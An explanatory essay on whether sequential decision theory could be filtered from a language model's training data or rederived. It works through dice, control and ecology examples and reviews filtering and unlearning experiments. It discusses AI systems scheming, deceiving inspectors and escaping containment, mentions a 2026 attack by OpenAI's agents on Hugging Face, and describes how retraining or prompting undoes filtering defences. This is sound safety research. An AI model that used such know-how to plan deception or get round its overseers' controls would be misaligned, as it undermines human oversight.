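# Whether sequential decision theory could be filtered out of an AI's training data, or would be rederived

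## What sequential decision theory is, and why some would leave it out

Sequential decision theory is the mathematics of choosing actions one after another when each action affects what the chooser can do later. It covers dynamic programming, optimal control and reinforcement learning. Engineers use it to steer rockets, shops use it to decide how much stock to order, and AI developers use it to train systems that play games or carry out long tasks.

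The theory matters to AI safety because some proposals call for AI systems that know science but lack the knowledge needed to scheme against people. Scheming takes planning, so the mathematics of planning looks like a candidate for removal. The questions are whether developers can filter the theory out of a model's training data and, if they can, whether a capable model would rederive it from the probability, calculus and algebra that remain.

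### One die, three rolls

A small game illustrates most of the theory. A player may roll a die up to three times. After each of the first two rolls, the player either collects the number showing, in dollars, or gives it up and rolls again. The player must accept the third roll.

The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which in this game is which roll it is and which face is up. The *actions* are stopping and rolling again. The *reward* is what an action yields immediately, which is the face value for stopping and zero for rolling again. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "keep any 6, otherwise roll again". The *value function* gives the expected total of future rewards from each state, under a given policy or under the best one.

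We can find the best policy by working backward from the last roll. A third roll is worth 3.5 on average, whatever came before. So on the second roll the player should keep a 4, 5 or 6 and reroll anything lower. That makes the second roll, before the die lands, worth (3.5 + 3.5 + 3.5 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 6 = 4.25. On the first roll the player should therefore keep only a 5 or a 6, which makes the whole game worth (4 × 4.25 + 5 + 6) / 6, or about 4.67.

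| Roll | Worth before the die lands | Faces to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 3.5 | all |
| Second | 4.25 | 4, 5, 6 |
| First | about 4.67 | 5, 6 |

If the first roll is a 4, a player who looked only one roll ahead would keep it, because it beats the 3.5 average of one more roll. But rolling again also gives the player the option of a third roll, which raises the value of continuing from 3.5 to 4.25, so rolling again is better. A player who keeps every 4 on either of the first two rolls averages 4.625, about four cents a game less than the best policy.

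The rule behind each line of the table is the *Bellman equation*, which carries the name of the American mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of ( r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) )

Here V(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The value of a state is the largest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state that any action gives. For "second roll, showing 4", stopping gives 4 and going on gives 0 + 3.5, so the value is 4. In problems with no last step, mathematicians usually multiply the expected value of the next state by a discount factor a little below 1, so that the total stays finite.

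*Dynamic programming* adds a way to compute the answer efficiently, by solving each smaller subproblem once and reusing the result. For decisions, this usually means working backwards from the last step. The dice game has twelve states in which the player has a choice (six faces on each of the first two rolls), so there are 2 to the power 12, or 4,096, possible policies. Working backwards takes twelve comparisons. With thirty rolls instead of three, it takes 174 comparisons, while the number of policies has more than fifty digits. The method requires the player to know the odds.

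*Optimal control* carries the idea over to systems that change continuously. A lunar lander has a height, a speed and a fuel load at every instant, and the pilot can alter the thrust at every instant too, so there is no list of steps to work back through. The theory describes the motion by a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u), with x for the state and u for the control, and looks for the control that makes a total cost, such as fuel burned, as small as possible. The value function becomes the least cost still to come, and the Bellman equation turns into a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

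−∂V/∂t = min over u of ( L(x, u) + ∇V · f(x, u) )

L is the cost per unit of time. Along the best path, the remaining cost falls at exactly the rate L.

*Reinforcement learning* drops the assumption that the chooser knows the odds. Suppose the die is loaded and nobody has told the player how. The player can still learn a policy from the rewards that play brings, by keeping a running estimate of what each position is worth. One such method, *temporal-difference learning*, corrects the estimate after every step towards the reward received plus the next state's estimate:

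V(s) ← V(s) + α ( r + V(s′) − V(s) )

If the player estimates the second roll's value at 3 and then rolls a 5, a step size α of 0.1 raises the estimate to 3.2. Over many games, the estimate settles near the true value without the player needing a table of odds.

### How developers keep a subject out of a model

A language model learns most of what it knows in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. A model that gets good at predicting papers on inventory control learns some inventory control without being explicitly taught it.

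*Data filtering* changes the corpus before that stage begins. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a simple form in which software scores every document for harmfulness and developers drop those above a threshold. The threshold determines how much useful knowledge is lost along with the harmful. A finer method filters individual tokens, the word pieces a model reads, and leaves the rest of the document in place. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines this method and calls its aim capability shaping, which means reducing unwanted abilities without harming desired ones. In a later post on dual-use knowledge, Anthropic called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it yields one model with one fixed set of capabilities.

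*Unlearning* tries to remove knowledge that a model already has. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, says the altered model should be equivalent to one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, or should at least behave like one, which is a much weaker condition. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) reports a test of whether unlearning methods remove information or only change behavior. The researchers divided sets of facts so that learning one part of a set should not help a model guess the other. They applied an unlearning method to all the facts, retrained the model on one part, and questioned it on the other. If the model could answer again, the information had never left its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). With every method they tried, well over half of the accuracy returned. Newer methods may do better, but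 the result explains why people who want a model to be ignorant of something would rather filter it out of the training data.

### The proposals to confine an AI to science

The best-known argument for leaving out a whole subject concerns knowledge of people. Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made it in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). In their example, an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and officials inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the design looks right, that is better evidence that it is good when the AI knows about transit but not about inspectors, because an AI with a good model of what people approve of may have fitted the design to its inspectors. They add that a system with an accurate picture of human psychology could far more easily hide its activity from people or manipulate them, and that a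 bug in a system full of knowledge about human preferences could lead to worse outcomes than a bug in one that solves abstract puzzles.

They do not claim the case is decisive. A system without any model of people is hard to use, since someone still has to specify the task. Even an abstract puzzle also carries some information about its designer. Any filter faces this second problem, because a subject leaves traces in texts that seem to be about something else.

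STEM AI, a 2020 proposal, addresses this worry by training a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it reasons about nothing outside that sandbox. Its work on protein folding or nanotechnology might be very valuable even if it could do nothing else. The proposal acknowledges that a model that reasons only about things inside its sandbox could still build other models that reason about things outside it.

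Neither proposal calls for removing planning theory from the training data, so removing it would go further than either does. Kumar and Garrabrant want to leave out models of humans. They suspect that such models make agent-like parts more likely to arise inside a system, because humans are agent-like, but they think the increase is small. One of their suggestions is to train an AI in a computer-generated virtual world instead of on human text and video, and developers ordinarily train systems in such worlds by reinforcement learning. STEM AI would by default include control theory, as engineering, and dynamic programming, as mathematics. Under that proposal, developers would deal with planning by inspecting the model's internals and either ruling out any internal optimization process or requiring that process to be *myopic*, meaning concerned only with the immediate step.

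The reason for the extension is simple, though. Knowledge of people could let a system deceive them, and planning could let it keep up the deception over many steps. Others have suggested similar filters. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a page of notes and replies on the forum LessWrong, points out that without filtering, future models will learn from detailed post-mortems of the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. A commenter on that page proposed leaving out everything about programming and hacking to make escape harder, but doubted that any developer would agree, because so much of the money is in coding. The page also quotes Sarah Edwards, a British member of parliament, who asked at a hearing in October 2026 why developers need to train models on everything, when a model for specific tasks might be easier to contain.

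The obvious drawback is that science involves planning. A chemist choosing a sequence of reactions faces a sequential decision problem, as does an engineer running a reactor or a biologist deciding which experiment to do next. A domain-restricted AI, one that its developers deliberately limit to certain fields, would be a worse scientist if it couldn't solve such problems at all.

### Would it work? Three answers

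The first answer is that filtering works, at least for precise technical knowledge. The main support is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models on a corpus without text about biological threats. The models knew little about those threats but kept their general knowledge.

People who replied to that work disagreed, arguing that filtering fails because a capable system reconstructs what is missing. One commenter on O'Brien's page gave the example of a model that has never read about bombs. It may have no answer to a request for a bomb, but someone could ask it for a compact device that releases a great deal of energy in under a second, and it might work out the rest from general physics and chemistry. On this view, a developer could prevent the reconstruction only by removing physics and chemistry altogether or by damaging the model's ability to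 reason, since the model would rebuild the harmful knowledge with the same abilities that make it useful. The commenter conceded that language models had so far been bad at this sort of invention, but that concession was about the models of 2025 and nobody should rely on it now. Another reply was that a model developers can so easily keep ignorant is not very smart.

An intermediate view is that filtering would give people more time. The commenter who wanted to remove hacking suggested something similar for texts on AI alignment and AI-caused disaster. The commenter argued that a superintelligent system could get far by theorizing on its own, but that not having read these texts might stall a less capable one and give people longer to stop it. O'Brien has moved close to this view. In autumn 2026 he wrote that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but would stop working as models improve,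 and he worried that his own earlier paper had been too optimistic.

O'Brien's reasons differ from the bomb argument. He has in mind open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. An attacker can restore the missing material by training such a model further on it or pasting it into the prompt. *Rederivation*, reaching a result by reasoning from what the model still knows, needs no outside help. Planning theory looks vulnerable to both. The Bellman equation fits on one line, so a user or a search tool can easily supply it. It can also be derived from its premises by anyone able to find the proof, whereas much of what makes a pathogen dangerous is laboratory fact that reasoning can't supply without the data. Success with biology is therefore weak evidence about a filter for planning theory, unless the proof is hard to find. The proof is short and needs little beyond the idea of an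 expected value.

### Words, theorems and skill

"Removing sequential decision theory" could mean removing its vocabulary, its theorems, or the AI's ability to solve sequential decision problems, and a filter might remove one of these without removing the others.

The vocabulary consists of terms like "Bellman equation", "value function" and "optimal control". A filter can find most of these by searching for them, but "policy" and "state" have so many other uses that a simple search would also remove many texts about law and politics. A model without the vocabulary would fail an exam that used it, but might still play the dice game perfectly, as many people who don't know the terms can.

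The theorems are the results themselves, however they are worded. For example, one result is that working backwards from the last step finds a best policy, and another is that no scheme that remembers the earlier rolls can beat it. To remove a theorem, developers have to find its restatements in other fields, the lemmas that lead up to it, and the applications from which a reader could work it out. The safety reason for doing this is that someone who knows the theorems can build a planner. The gap in STEM AI was that a model confined to science might build other systems without its limits.

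To test for the ability, one can give the model a new problem, such as the same game with a twenty-sided die, and see whether it keeps a 14 or better on the first roll and an 11 or better on the second (a 13 on the first roll is a tie). It could learn to do this from annotated chess games, household budgeting advice or the plots of heist novels, and a filter for decision theory would probably miss all of these. Yet this ability is what someone who fears a scheming AI most needs to remove, and a model that has lost every technical term but can still plan several steps ahead is no safer in that respect.

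Sequential decision theory may also be inseparable from knowledge that developers want to keep. Microscope AI, a companion proposal to STEM AI, would train a model only to predict, and people would read off what it had learned and make the decisions themselves. But according to its own description, there may be no line between predicting and planning. To answer what the best action is for a given agent in a given state, a model probably has to run some kind of optimization, and a useful model of biology or economics would have to answer many questions of that form.

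## Where the theory appears in scientific writing

Sequential decision theory appears in works about the theory itself, in other sciences that use its mathematics, and in computer code. It is easy to recognize in a control textbook that derives the Bellman equation and names it. It is harder to recognize in a paper on foraging birds, which may use the same equation with different letters, or in a program, which may contain it as one line inside a loop, with no explanation.

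### Books and papers about the theory

The theory is easiest to find in textbooks. A typical course on dynamic programming begins by working backwards through problems that have a last step, such as how much stock to order each month until the end of a season. It then moves on to problems without an end and problems where the odds are unknown. Control engineers learn much of the same material through differential equations. Operations research, which applies mathematics to business and logistics, adds practical questions like when to overhaul a machine or how many airline seats to hold back for late bookings.

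Some of this literature explains planning without a value function. In *model predictive control* (MPC), a controller computes the best series of moves for, say, the next twenty seconds and carries out only the first. It then measures the system's new state and computes again. Each series is found by ordinary numerical optimization, so a paper can describe a working planner without mentioning Bellman.

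The most convenient public record of recent papers is arXiv, a free server where researchers in mathematics, physics and computing post their work. Its listing for optimization and control, *Authors and titles for October 2025* (2025), has 670 entries. Judging by their titles, 17 of the first 50 concern control, dynamic games or when to stop, and most of the others concern finding the best value of something once. At that rate, about 230 of the month's papers were on the theory. That estimate is rough, because even a random sample of 50 would leave the true share anywhere between about a fifth and nearly a half, and these were the first 50 of the month, not a random sample.

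A paper's category is also a poor guide to its subject. One paper in that group uses optimal control to estimate a probability density, a standard task in statistics. Another applies stochastic control and stopping to fish farming, and its author also filed it under computational finance and risk management.

The robotics listing, *Authors and titles for March 2026* (2026), is larger, with 1,302 entries. Three of the first fifty titles include the words "reinforcement learning", and fourteen others mention control, planning, trajectories or policies. Several of the rest concern vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Such a model is a policy in the theory's exact sense, but a search for the theory's vocabulary would miss those titles.

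Reinforcement learning has no arXiv category of its own. Authors file it with the rest of machine learning, under computer science. *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 computer science articles for the year, plus 15,395 cross-lists (papers filed mainly under another subject). Systems and control belongs to electrical engineering and systems science, which had 901 articles and 448 cross-lists in January 2026, according to *Article statistics for 2026*. These totals include many papers unrelated to decisions, and we can't add the categories together because authors often list one paper in several. For example, a paper on steering a boom crane appears under robotics as well as systems and control.

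### The same mathematics in other sciences

A *recursion* is a formula that gets the answer to a problem from the answers to smaller versions of the same problem. The Bellman equation is a recursion with two special features: its maximum is over actions someone can still take, and its sum averages over what may happen next. Many scientific methods use a similar recursion without either feature. A reader of those methods learns how to search an enormous number of combinations with little computation, but not how to give something up now for something later.

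The fields also use different words, as six cases illustrate.

| Case | The "state" | The "action" | What the field calls the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence alignment | how far along each sequence | none | alignment score |
| Viterbi algorithm | a hidden condition at one moment | none | path probability |
| Consumption and growth | wealth or capital | how much to consume | lifetime utility |
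| Behavioural ecology | energy reserves and time | where to feed | expected fitness |
| Early exercise of options | share price and time | exercise or hold | option price |
| Adaptive treatment | the patient's history so far | next treatment | expected outcome |

Biologists align two DNA or protein sequences to see which parts correspond. They slide the letters against each other and insert gaps where one sequence seems to have lost or gained something. The Needleman–Wunsch algorithm finds the alignment with the highest score. If F(i, j) is the best score for the first i letters of one sequence and the first j letters of the other, then

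F(i, j) = max( F(i−1, j−1) + s, F(i−1, j) − d, F(i, j−1) − d )

where s is the score for pairing the two latest letters and d is the penalty for a gap. Suppose a match earns 1 point and a mismatch or a gap costs 1. Then GAT and GT align best as GAT over G–T, with two matches and one gap, for a score of 1. For two sequences of a hundred letters, the algorithm fills in about 10,000 cells of a table, although there are more than 10⁷⁰ possible alignments.

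Sequence alignment is dynamic programming, and biology textbooks describe it that way, but it involves no agent choosing actions. The sequences already exist, and the algorithm finds the highest-scoring way to match them. A model trained on this material would learn the recursion but not how to use it to choose actions.

The same goes for the Viterbi algorithm, which engineers use to decode radio signals and biologists use to find genes. It takes a series of observations and finds the most probable series of hidden conditions behind them. Imagine a wristband that records whether its wearer is still or moving each minute, and a program that has to infer whether the person was asleep or awake. Sleepers lie still in 90% of minutes and people who are awake in 40%. Either condition carries over to the next minute with probability 90%, and at the start they are equally likely. For each minute and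 each condition, the algorithm keeps only the most probable path that ends there:

v(t, j) = e(j) × max over i of ( v(t−1, i) × a(i, j) )

Here e(j) is the probability that condition j produces what the band recorded, and a(i, j) is the probability of passing from i to j. If the band records still, moving, still, the first minute alone favors sleep, 0.45 to 0.20, but the most probable full path is awake throughout, at 0.039 against 0.033 for asleep throughout. As in the dice game, looking at one step alone gives the wrong answer, but here the program's conclusion can't affect what happens because the wearer's night is already over.

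Alignment and the Viterbi algorithm both return a single path through fixed data. A decision maker facing chance needs a policy instead, because the best next action depends on how the last one turned out. The difference is smaller when the results of actions are certain. Finding the fastest route across a grid of streets is the same calculation as alignment, with junctions in place of letter positions and travel times in place of penalties. Texts on alignment and Viterbi contain little about planning, but they matter a good deal for rederivation, because a model that has learned these methods can already break a problem into overlapping pieces and store the results. It would have to add only actions and expected values.

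In economics the agent returns. A household with wealth w decides how much to consume this year, c, and invests the rest at a gross return R:

V(w) = max over c of ( u(c) + β V(R(w − c)) )

The function u measures satisfaction, and β is the discount factor. This is the Bellman equation without uncertainty, and many economists call it the Bellman equation. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption and the household has no other income, the best policy is to consume a fraction 1 − β of wealth every year, whatever the return. When β is 0.95, that fraction is 5%. Growth models apply the same equation to a whole country, with capital as the state and a production function in place of the bank account.

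Economics teaches choice over time, and can do so without the recursion. Many texts use the *Euler equation*, u′(c₁) = βR u′(c₂), under which the last dollar should do as much good spent this year as saved and spent next year. A student who knows only this condition can still solve a savings problem. Sequence alignment is the opposite case, since a text on it can contain the recursion without any choice over time.

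Behavioural ecologists use stochastic dynamic programming to predict what an animal should do as its condition changes. For example, a small bird might need three units of fat at dusk to survive the night. One feeding patch always yields one unit an hour, and another yields either two units or nothing, with equal odds. With one hour left, a bird that has two units should choose the safe patch, where it is certain to survive. A bird with one unit should choose the risky patch, which gives it an even chance, because the safe patch would leave it one unit short. With two hours left, a bird with one unit is certain to survive if it uses the safe patch both times, but has only a three in four chance if it tries the risky patch first. A bird with one unit should therefore choose the safe patch when two hours remain and the risky patch when only one does.

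An ecological model of a bird's behaviour can give a complete lesson in sequential choice, with states, actions, chance and a final reward, without using the word "policy" or mentioning machines. Ecologists assume that natural selection favoured birds whose habits come close to the calculated answer, not that the birds do the arithmetic.

Finance has a version with just two actions, in which the holder of an American option decides whether to use it now or wait. Suppose a share is at $80 and the holder has the right to sell it for $100. One period remains, in which the share will go to $96 or $64, and cash earns 5%. Selling now brings $20. Waiting brings $4 or $36, which traders weight at 62.5% and 37.5%, the probabilities at which the share would earn the same 5% as cash on average. Waiting is worth (0.625 × 4 + 0.375 × 36) / 1.05, or $15.24, so the holder should sell. If the share were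 at $100 and could go to $120 or $80, selling would gain nothing and waiting would be worth $7.14.

This has the same structure as the dice game. Finance texts call the value of waiting the *continuation value*. They teach a narrow kind of choice over time, because the holder's choice affects only whether they still have an option, not the share price.

In medicine, an adaptive treatment rule specifies what to try first and what to try next depending on the response. Statisticians call this a *dynamic treatment regime*. Suppose drug A cures 50 patients in 100 and drug B cures 40. After A fails, a second treatment cures only 10% of the remaining patients, but after B fails it cures 40%. Starting with A cures 55 patients in all and starting with B cures 64, so a doctor who compared only the first-stage results would choose the wrong drug.

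Statisticians find such rules by working backwards. They estimate from trial data which second treatment does best for each kind of patient, then compare the first treatments, assuming that doctors will follow each with the best second one. One common method shares its name, Q-learning, with a reinforcement learning algorithm. Of the six cases, this is the closest to reinforcement learning, because the researchers have to learn the odds from outcomes. Anyone building a medical AI would also want to keep this text in the training data.

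### Code

A programmer can write the Bellman equation, with discount factor g, in one line of Python:

`V[s] = max(r[s][a] + g * sum(P[s][a][t] * V[t] for t in S) for a in A)`

Repeating this line over every state until the numbers stop changing gives the value of the best policy. Textbooks call this value iteration, but the program works just as well with other variable names and no comments.

Software libraries can hide the theory further. SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, has a function that solves the *Riccati equation*. The Bellman equation reduces to this matrix equation when a system's dynamics are linear and its costs are quadratic. An engineer can use the function to get an optimal controller for a drone or a chemical plant without having seen the derivation. The function's source code is mostly linear algebra, but example programs that call it show how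 to state a control problem.

Simulation environments define a decision problem but do not include its solution. In a standard beginner's exercise, a cart has to balance a pole, and the program gives one point for every step the pole stays up. The code consists of the equations of motion, the permitted actions, the reward and the condition for ending the run. A reader could learn from it what a state, an action and a reward are, but not a policy for balancing the pole.

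Beginners probably meet dynamic programming most often in programming exercises. A popular one asks for the fewest coins that make a given sum. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, always taking the largest coin makes 6 as 4 + 1 + 1, but the best answer is 3 + 3. The recursion tries each coin and adds one to the best answer for the remaining sum. Picking a coin is only nominally a choice, because the order of the coins doesn't matter and nothing uncertain happens between picks. Other exercises, such as moving a robot across a grid where it sometimes slips, are full decision problems. Both kinds appear on the same websites under the same heading.

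Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, measured ten corpora that developers use to train models. The second largest was The Stack, a collection of source code with 545 million documents and 1.5 trillion tokens. Those totals show only how much text a filter would have to search. A search for "Bellman" would find the well-commented solvers but miss the line above.

### How much text there is

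No study appears to have measured what share of a training corpus concerns sequential decision theory, but existing tools could give a partial count. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a public search service that counts phrases of any length in several open corpora. One of the largest, according to the service's guide, *API Endpoint*, is DCLM-baseline, a web corpus of 2.95 billion documents and 4.3 trillion tokens. Elazar and colleagues built a search tool that can count the documents containing a phrase.

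The number of documents that mention the theory can understate how much text discusses it. The longest document in two of the corpora that Elazar and colleagues examined is a social science encyclopedia of 28 million tokens, which would count once whether it mentioned Markov decision processes in one footnote or in fifty articles. Duplicates can inflate the count. About half the documents in RedPajama and more than 60% of those in The Pile, both popular corpora, are copies of others.

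The phrases themselves cause more trouble:

- "Dynamic programming" matches every text on sequence alignment, and also every page that describes Python as "a dynamic programming language".
- "Bellman equation" matches the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation too, but misses "Bellman's equation", "optimality equation" and the formula itself.
- "Markov decision process", the usual name for a problem with states, actions and known odds, is precise. Many authors write "MDP" after the first mention, though, and ecologists and economists often don't use the term at all.
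- "Reinforcement learning" matches psychology papers on reward, as well as any news story that mentions how a chatbot was trained.

A search for "reinforcement learning" in one life-science journal, eLife, returned 769 results, which shows how far the vocabulary has spread into neuroscience. The first two are about how people infer another person's rewards and how adolescents respond to outcomes worse than they expected. The count includes papers that only mention the phrase, and leaves out papers on the foraging models unless they use it.

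Counts of research papers are also a poor guide to what a language model is trained on. *Monthly Submissions* (2026) lists 2,980,812 submissions to arXiv between its opening in 1991 and 12 March 2026. That is about one for every thousand documents in DCLM-baseline. Papers are much longer than the average web page, so their share of the tokens would be larger, but most of a general corpus comes from other sources.

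The best evidence on that larger mass comes from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which sorted a 200-billion-token sample of web text into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats. A large language model labelled example pages, and the researchers used those labels to train a small model that classified the whole sample. Science and technology, which includes mathematics and engineering, made up 4.1% of the text, and software development, which includes algorithms, made up just over 2%. By format, academic writing came to 2.7%.

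None of the 24 topics is control or decision theory, and each page gets only one topic. A page on option pricing would probably go under finance and business (7.5% of the text), one on treatment rules under health (6.5%) and one on chess strategy under games (3.0%). The labels are also not accurate enough to find a small subject, since the small model disagreed with the large one about 6.5% of the time even on pages where the large one was confident.

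We can still put rough limits on the amount of text about the theory itself. The roughly 230 control papers from October 2025 are 1.6% of that month's optimization and computer science articles combined (670 + 13,732). Academic writing on the web also includes law, history and medicine, so 1% is a reasonable low figure for the theory's share of academic writing. The high figure also counts robotics papers. If the 17 titles in 50 that use the theory's words are typical, the March listing holds about 440 such papers, and adding them brings the share to just under 5%. We double that to 10% to allow for machine learning papers on the theory, which have no category of their own. We apply the high figure to all science and software pages, to include tutorials and forum answers.

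| Estimate | Text it applies to | Assumed share about the theory | Share of the whole web sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | academic writing, 2.7% | 1% | 0.027% |
| High | science and software pages, about 6.3% | 10% | 0.63% |

In a sample of 200 billion tokens, that is between 54 million and about 1.3 billion tokens. If a long textbook has 300,000 tokens, even the low figure equals 180 textbooks. The assumed shares are guesses from a hundred titles in two months, and the true figure could lie outside the range. The range also leaves out most of the economics, ecology, finance and medicine, because there is no comparable basis for estimating them, and all the code that developers add from collections like The Stack.

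A real training corpus would probably contain a larger share of text about the theory than the raw web does, because developers favour educational text. Wettig and colleagues found that one widely used quality filter raised science and technology from 4.1% of the text to 15.8%, and academic writing from 2.7% to 9.7%. Under the same assumptions, the low estimate rises to about 0.1%, and the high estimate rises to 1.6% counting science pages alone. Some developers also add academic papers directly. One such collection, peS2o, has 44 billion tokens. If 1% of them concern the theory, that adds 440 million tokens, eight times the low estimate for the entire web sample.

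## Filters built for dangerous biology and for medicine

Two experiments show in detail how well data filtering works. In one, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats. In the other, researchers removed medicine and tried to keep biology. As with planning theory, the unwanted text in both subjects is mixed in with science that developers want a model to learn.

### A blocklist and a classifier

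O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public test with 1,273 multiple-choice questions, to define the unwanted subject. The questions cover facts and laboratory techniques related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves, so the test measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly. It comes with a *forget set* of 24,453 papers, which contain material a model should not know, and a *retain set* of 66,360 papers on general biology, which it should still know.

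The first stage of the filter was a blocklist. A language model went through 15,231 papers from the forget set and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The researchers kept a term only if the unwanted papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms. Any document in the corpus with two or more of these terms went to the second stage, where a small classifier estimated how likely it was to be about the unwanted subject. Documents that scored above a threshold were removed.

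The blocklist is crude because its terms include "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses", which appear on many harmless pages. On a set of labelled documents, it caught 98% of the unwanted ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else. The classifier is meant to keep those documents in the corpus. The strongest filter in the study skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus, or about 35 million web pages. A much milder filter removed 0.94%, taking out only documents the classifier rated more likely than not to be unwanted.

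The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens included extra scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions, which the researchers also filtered. The filtered models were trained twice on a little of the remaining text to make up for the missing documents. Running both filtering stages over the whole corpus added 0.83% to the training computation. The blocklist search alone takes almost no computation.

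### Scores on the biology test

Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore showed three other models the answer choices without the questions, and discarded the 405 questions that all three got right. They also made a version that hides the choices from the model and counts as its answer whichever choice it finds most probable as a continuation of the question.

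| Filter | Biology test, choices shown | Biology test, choices hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |

With the choices hidden, both filters lowered the score to about the level of guessing. The average score on four standard tests of general knowledge hardly changed. It rose slightly with the two-stage filter, but this is weak evidence that filtering helps, because most of the rise came from one test where the model predicts the last word of a passage.

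With the choices shown, the filtered models still scored ten points above chance. Some of that may be knowledge that got past the filter. The researchers suspect that the models also used general tricks for multiple-choice questions, and a model that knows ordinary biology could sometimes rule out a wrong answer. Filtering had also removed many exam questions, so the researchers checked whether the filtered models scored lower because they were unfamiliar with the format. They further trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them remained.

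*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study at Anthropic, found a smaller effect from removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the distance to the 25% expected from guessing. By the same measure, the blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues took the biology score about 42% of the way to chance with choices shown and all the way with choices hidden. But Anthropic's unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so there was little knowledge for the filter to remove or for the test to detect. Anthropic's filter caused no significant drop on any of the harmless tests.

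Other developers have disclosed much less. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several companies had mentioned filtering harmful text from their training data, but that none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they judged the result. O'Brien and colleagues published a version of the study at a machine learning conference in 2026, with the same headline figures and model size.

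### Retraining a filtered model

As with unlearning, retraining can show whether a model with a low score lacks the knowledge or only hides it.

The researchers compared their filtered models with models protected by *circuit breaking*, a method that developers apply after pretraining to scramble a model's internal activity whenever that activity resembles what the unwanted subject produces. They then trained both kinds of model further on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. The circuit-breaking protection soon failed, and those models' biology scores rose although the new text taught no such biology. The filtered models' scores stayed the same. This is good evidence that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and that filtering had kept most of it out.

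In a harder test, the researchers retrained the models on the forget set itself. They went through it twice, in 10,000 steps totalling about 300 million tokens, or as much text as a thousand long textbooks. This took 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best earlier protections.

But the researchers point out that this is still little retraining in absolute terms. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good material, since the WMDP tests and their collections of papers cost over $200,000 to make. That obstacle would hardly exist for a subject with cheap textbooks, like planning theory.

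They also tried adding false information. A language model rewrote the forget set with wrong names, numbers and mechanisms, and the researchers mixed the results into the last part of training. They expected that a model that had learned false information about the subject would be harder to retrain than one that had learned nothing about it. The false papers gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and training on them often raised scores on the biology test. Since the facts in them were wrong, the papers probably raised scores by making the models more familiar with the vocabulary and therefore better at guessing.

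### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues also tested what happens when the missing knowledge is put in the prompt. They had a language model write a difficult question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. In the closed-book version, a model sees only the question. In the open-book version, it also sees the abstract, which contains the answer.

The filtered models did well on the open-book version. They lacked the facts but could still find the relevant part of a technical paragraph. Models with circuit breaking did badly even when given the answer, because the method interferes with any use of the subject, including reading about it. Combining the two methods therefore gave better protection than either alone. No combination stopped an attacker who retrained the model and then gave it the abstract.

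How much this matters depends on who is using the model. The researchers note that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. A company that keeps control of its model could even use the result by giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge. O'Brien later argued that a robust defence for open-weight models would have to stop them from reasoning about the subject in context as well as from learning it. He thinks this will require new science and that scaling up known methods won't be enough.

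Of the tests in either experiment, the open-book test comes closest to testing rederivation, but it is still far from doing so because each abstract states the answer and the model only has to find it. A rederivation test would give the model the premises and require it to work out the conclusion.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards whole pages, and a page that is mostly about something else can still teach a little of the unwanted subject. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford give an example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. In 2019 Radford and others trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on English documents. Some of these contained scraps of French, such as an English sentence that ended "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". A filter that removed only French documents would have kept that sentence. GPT-2 learned basic French from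 such scraps, which researchers could elicit with a suitable prompt.

Rathi and Radford found that medical content is also scattered across documents. In their corpus, a large collection of educational web pages, only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens. Their document filter marked 18% of documents as medical, so it let through many medical fragments in the rest. Only half the tokens in the marked documents were about medicine, so the other half of what the filter discarded was useful text.

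The alternative is to remove only the medical tokens, which the researchers did in two ways. In the sentence "The ferry left late because the captain had appendicitis," the medical word is "appendicitis." Normally a model adjusts its weights to predict every word better. With *loss masking*, the model still reads "appendicitis" but doesn't adjust its weights to predict it. With *token removal*, a placeholder replaces the word, so the model never sees it.

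Loss masking leaves the sentence intact, which gives the model context for what follows. If the next sentence says that the captain was in hospital, "appendicitis" explains why. But the model may learn something about appendicitis by predicting the words around it. Token removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

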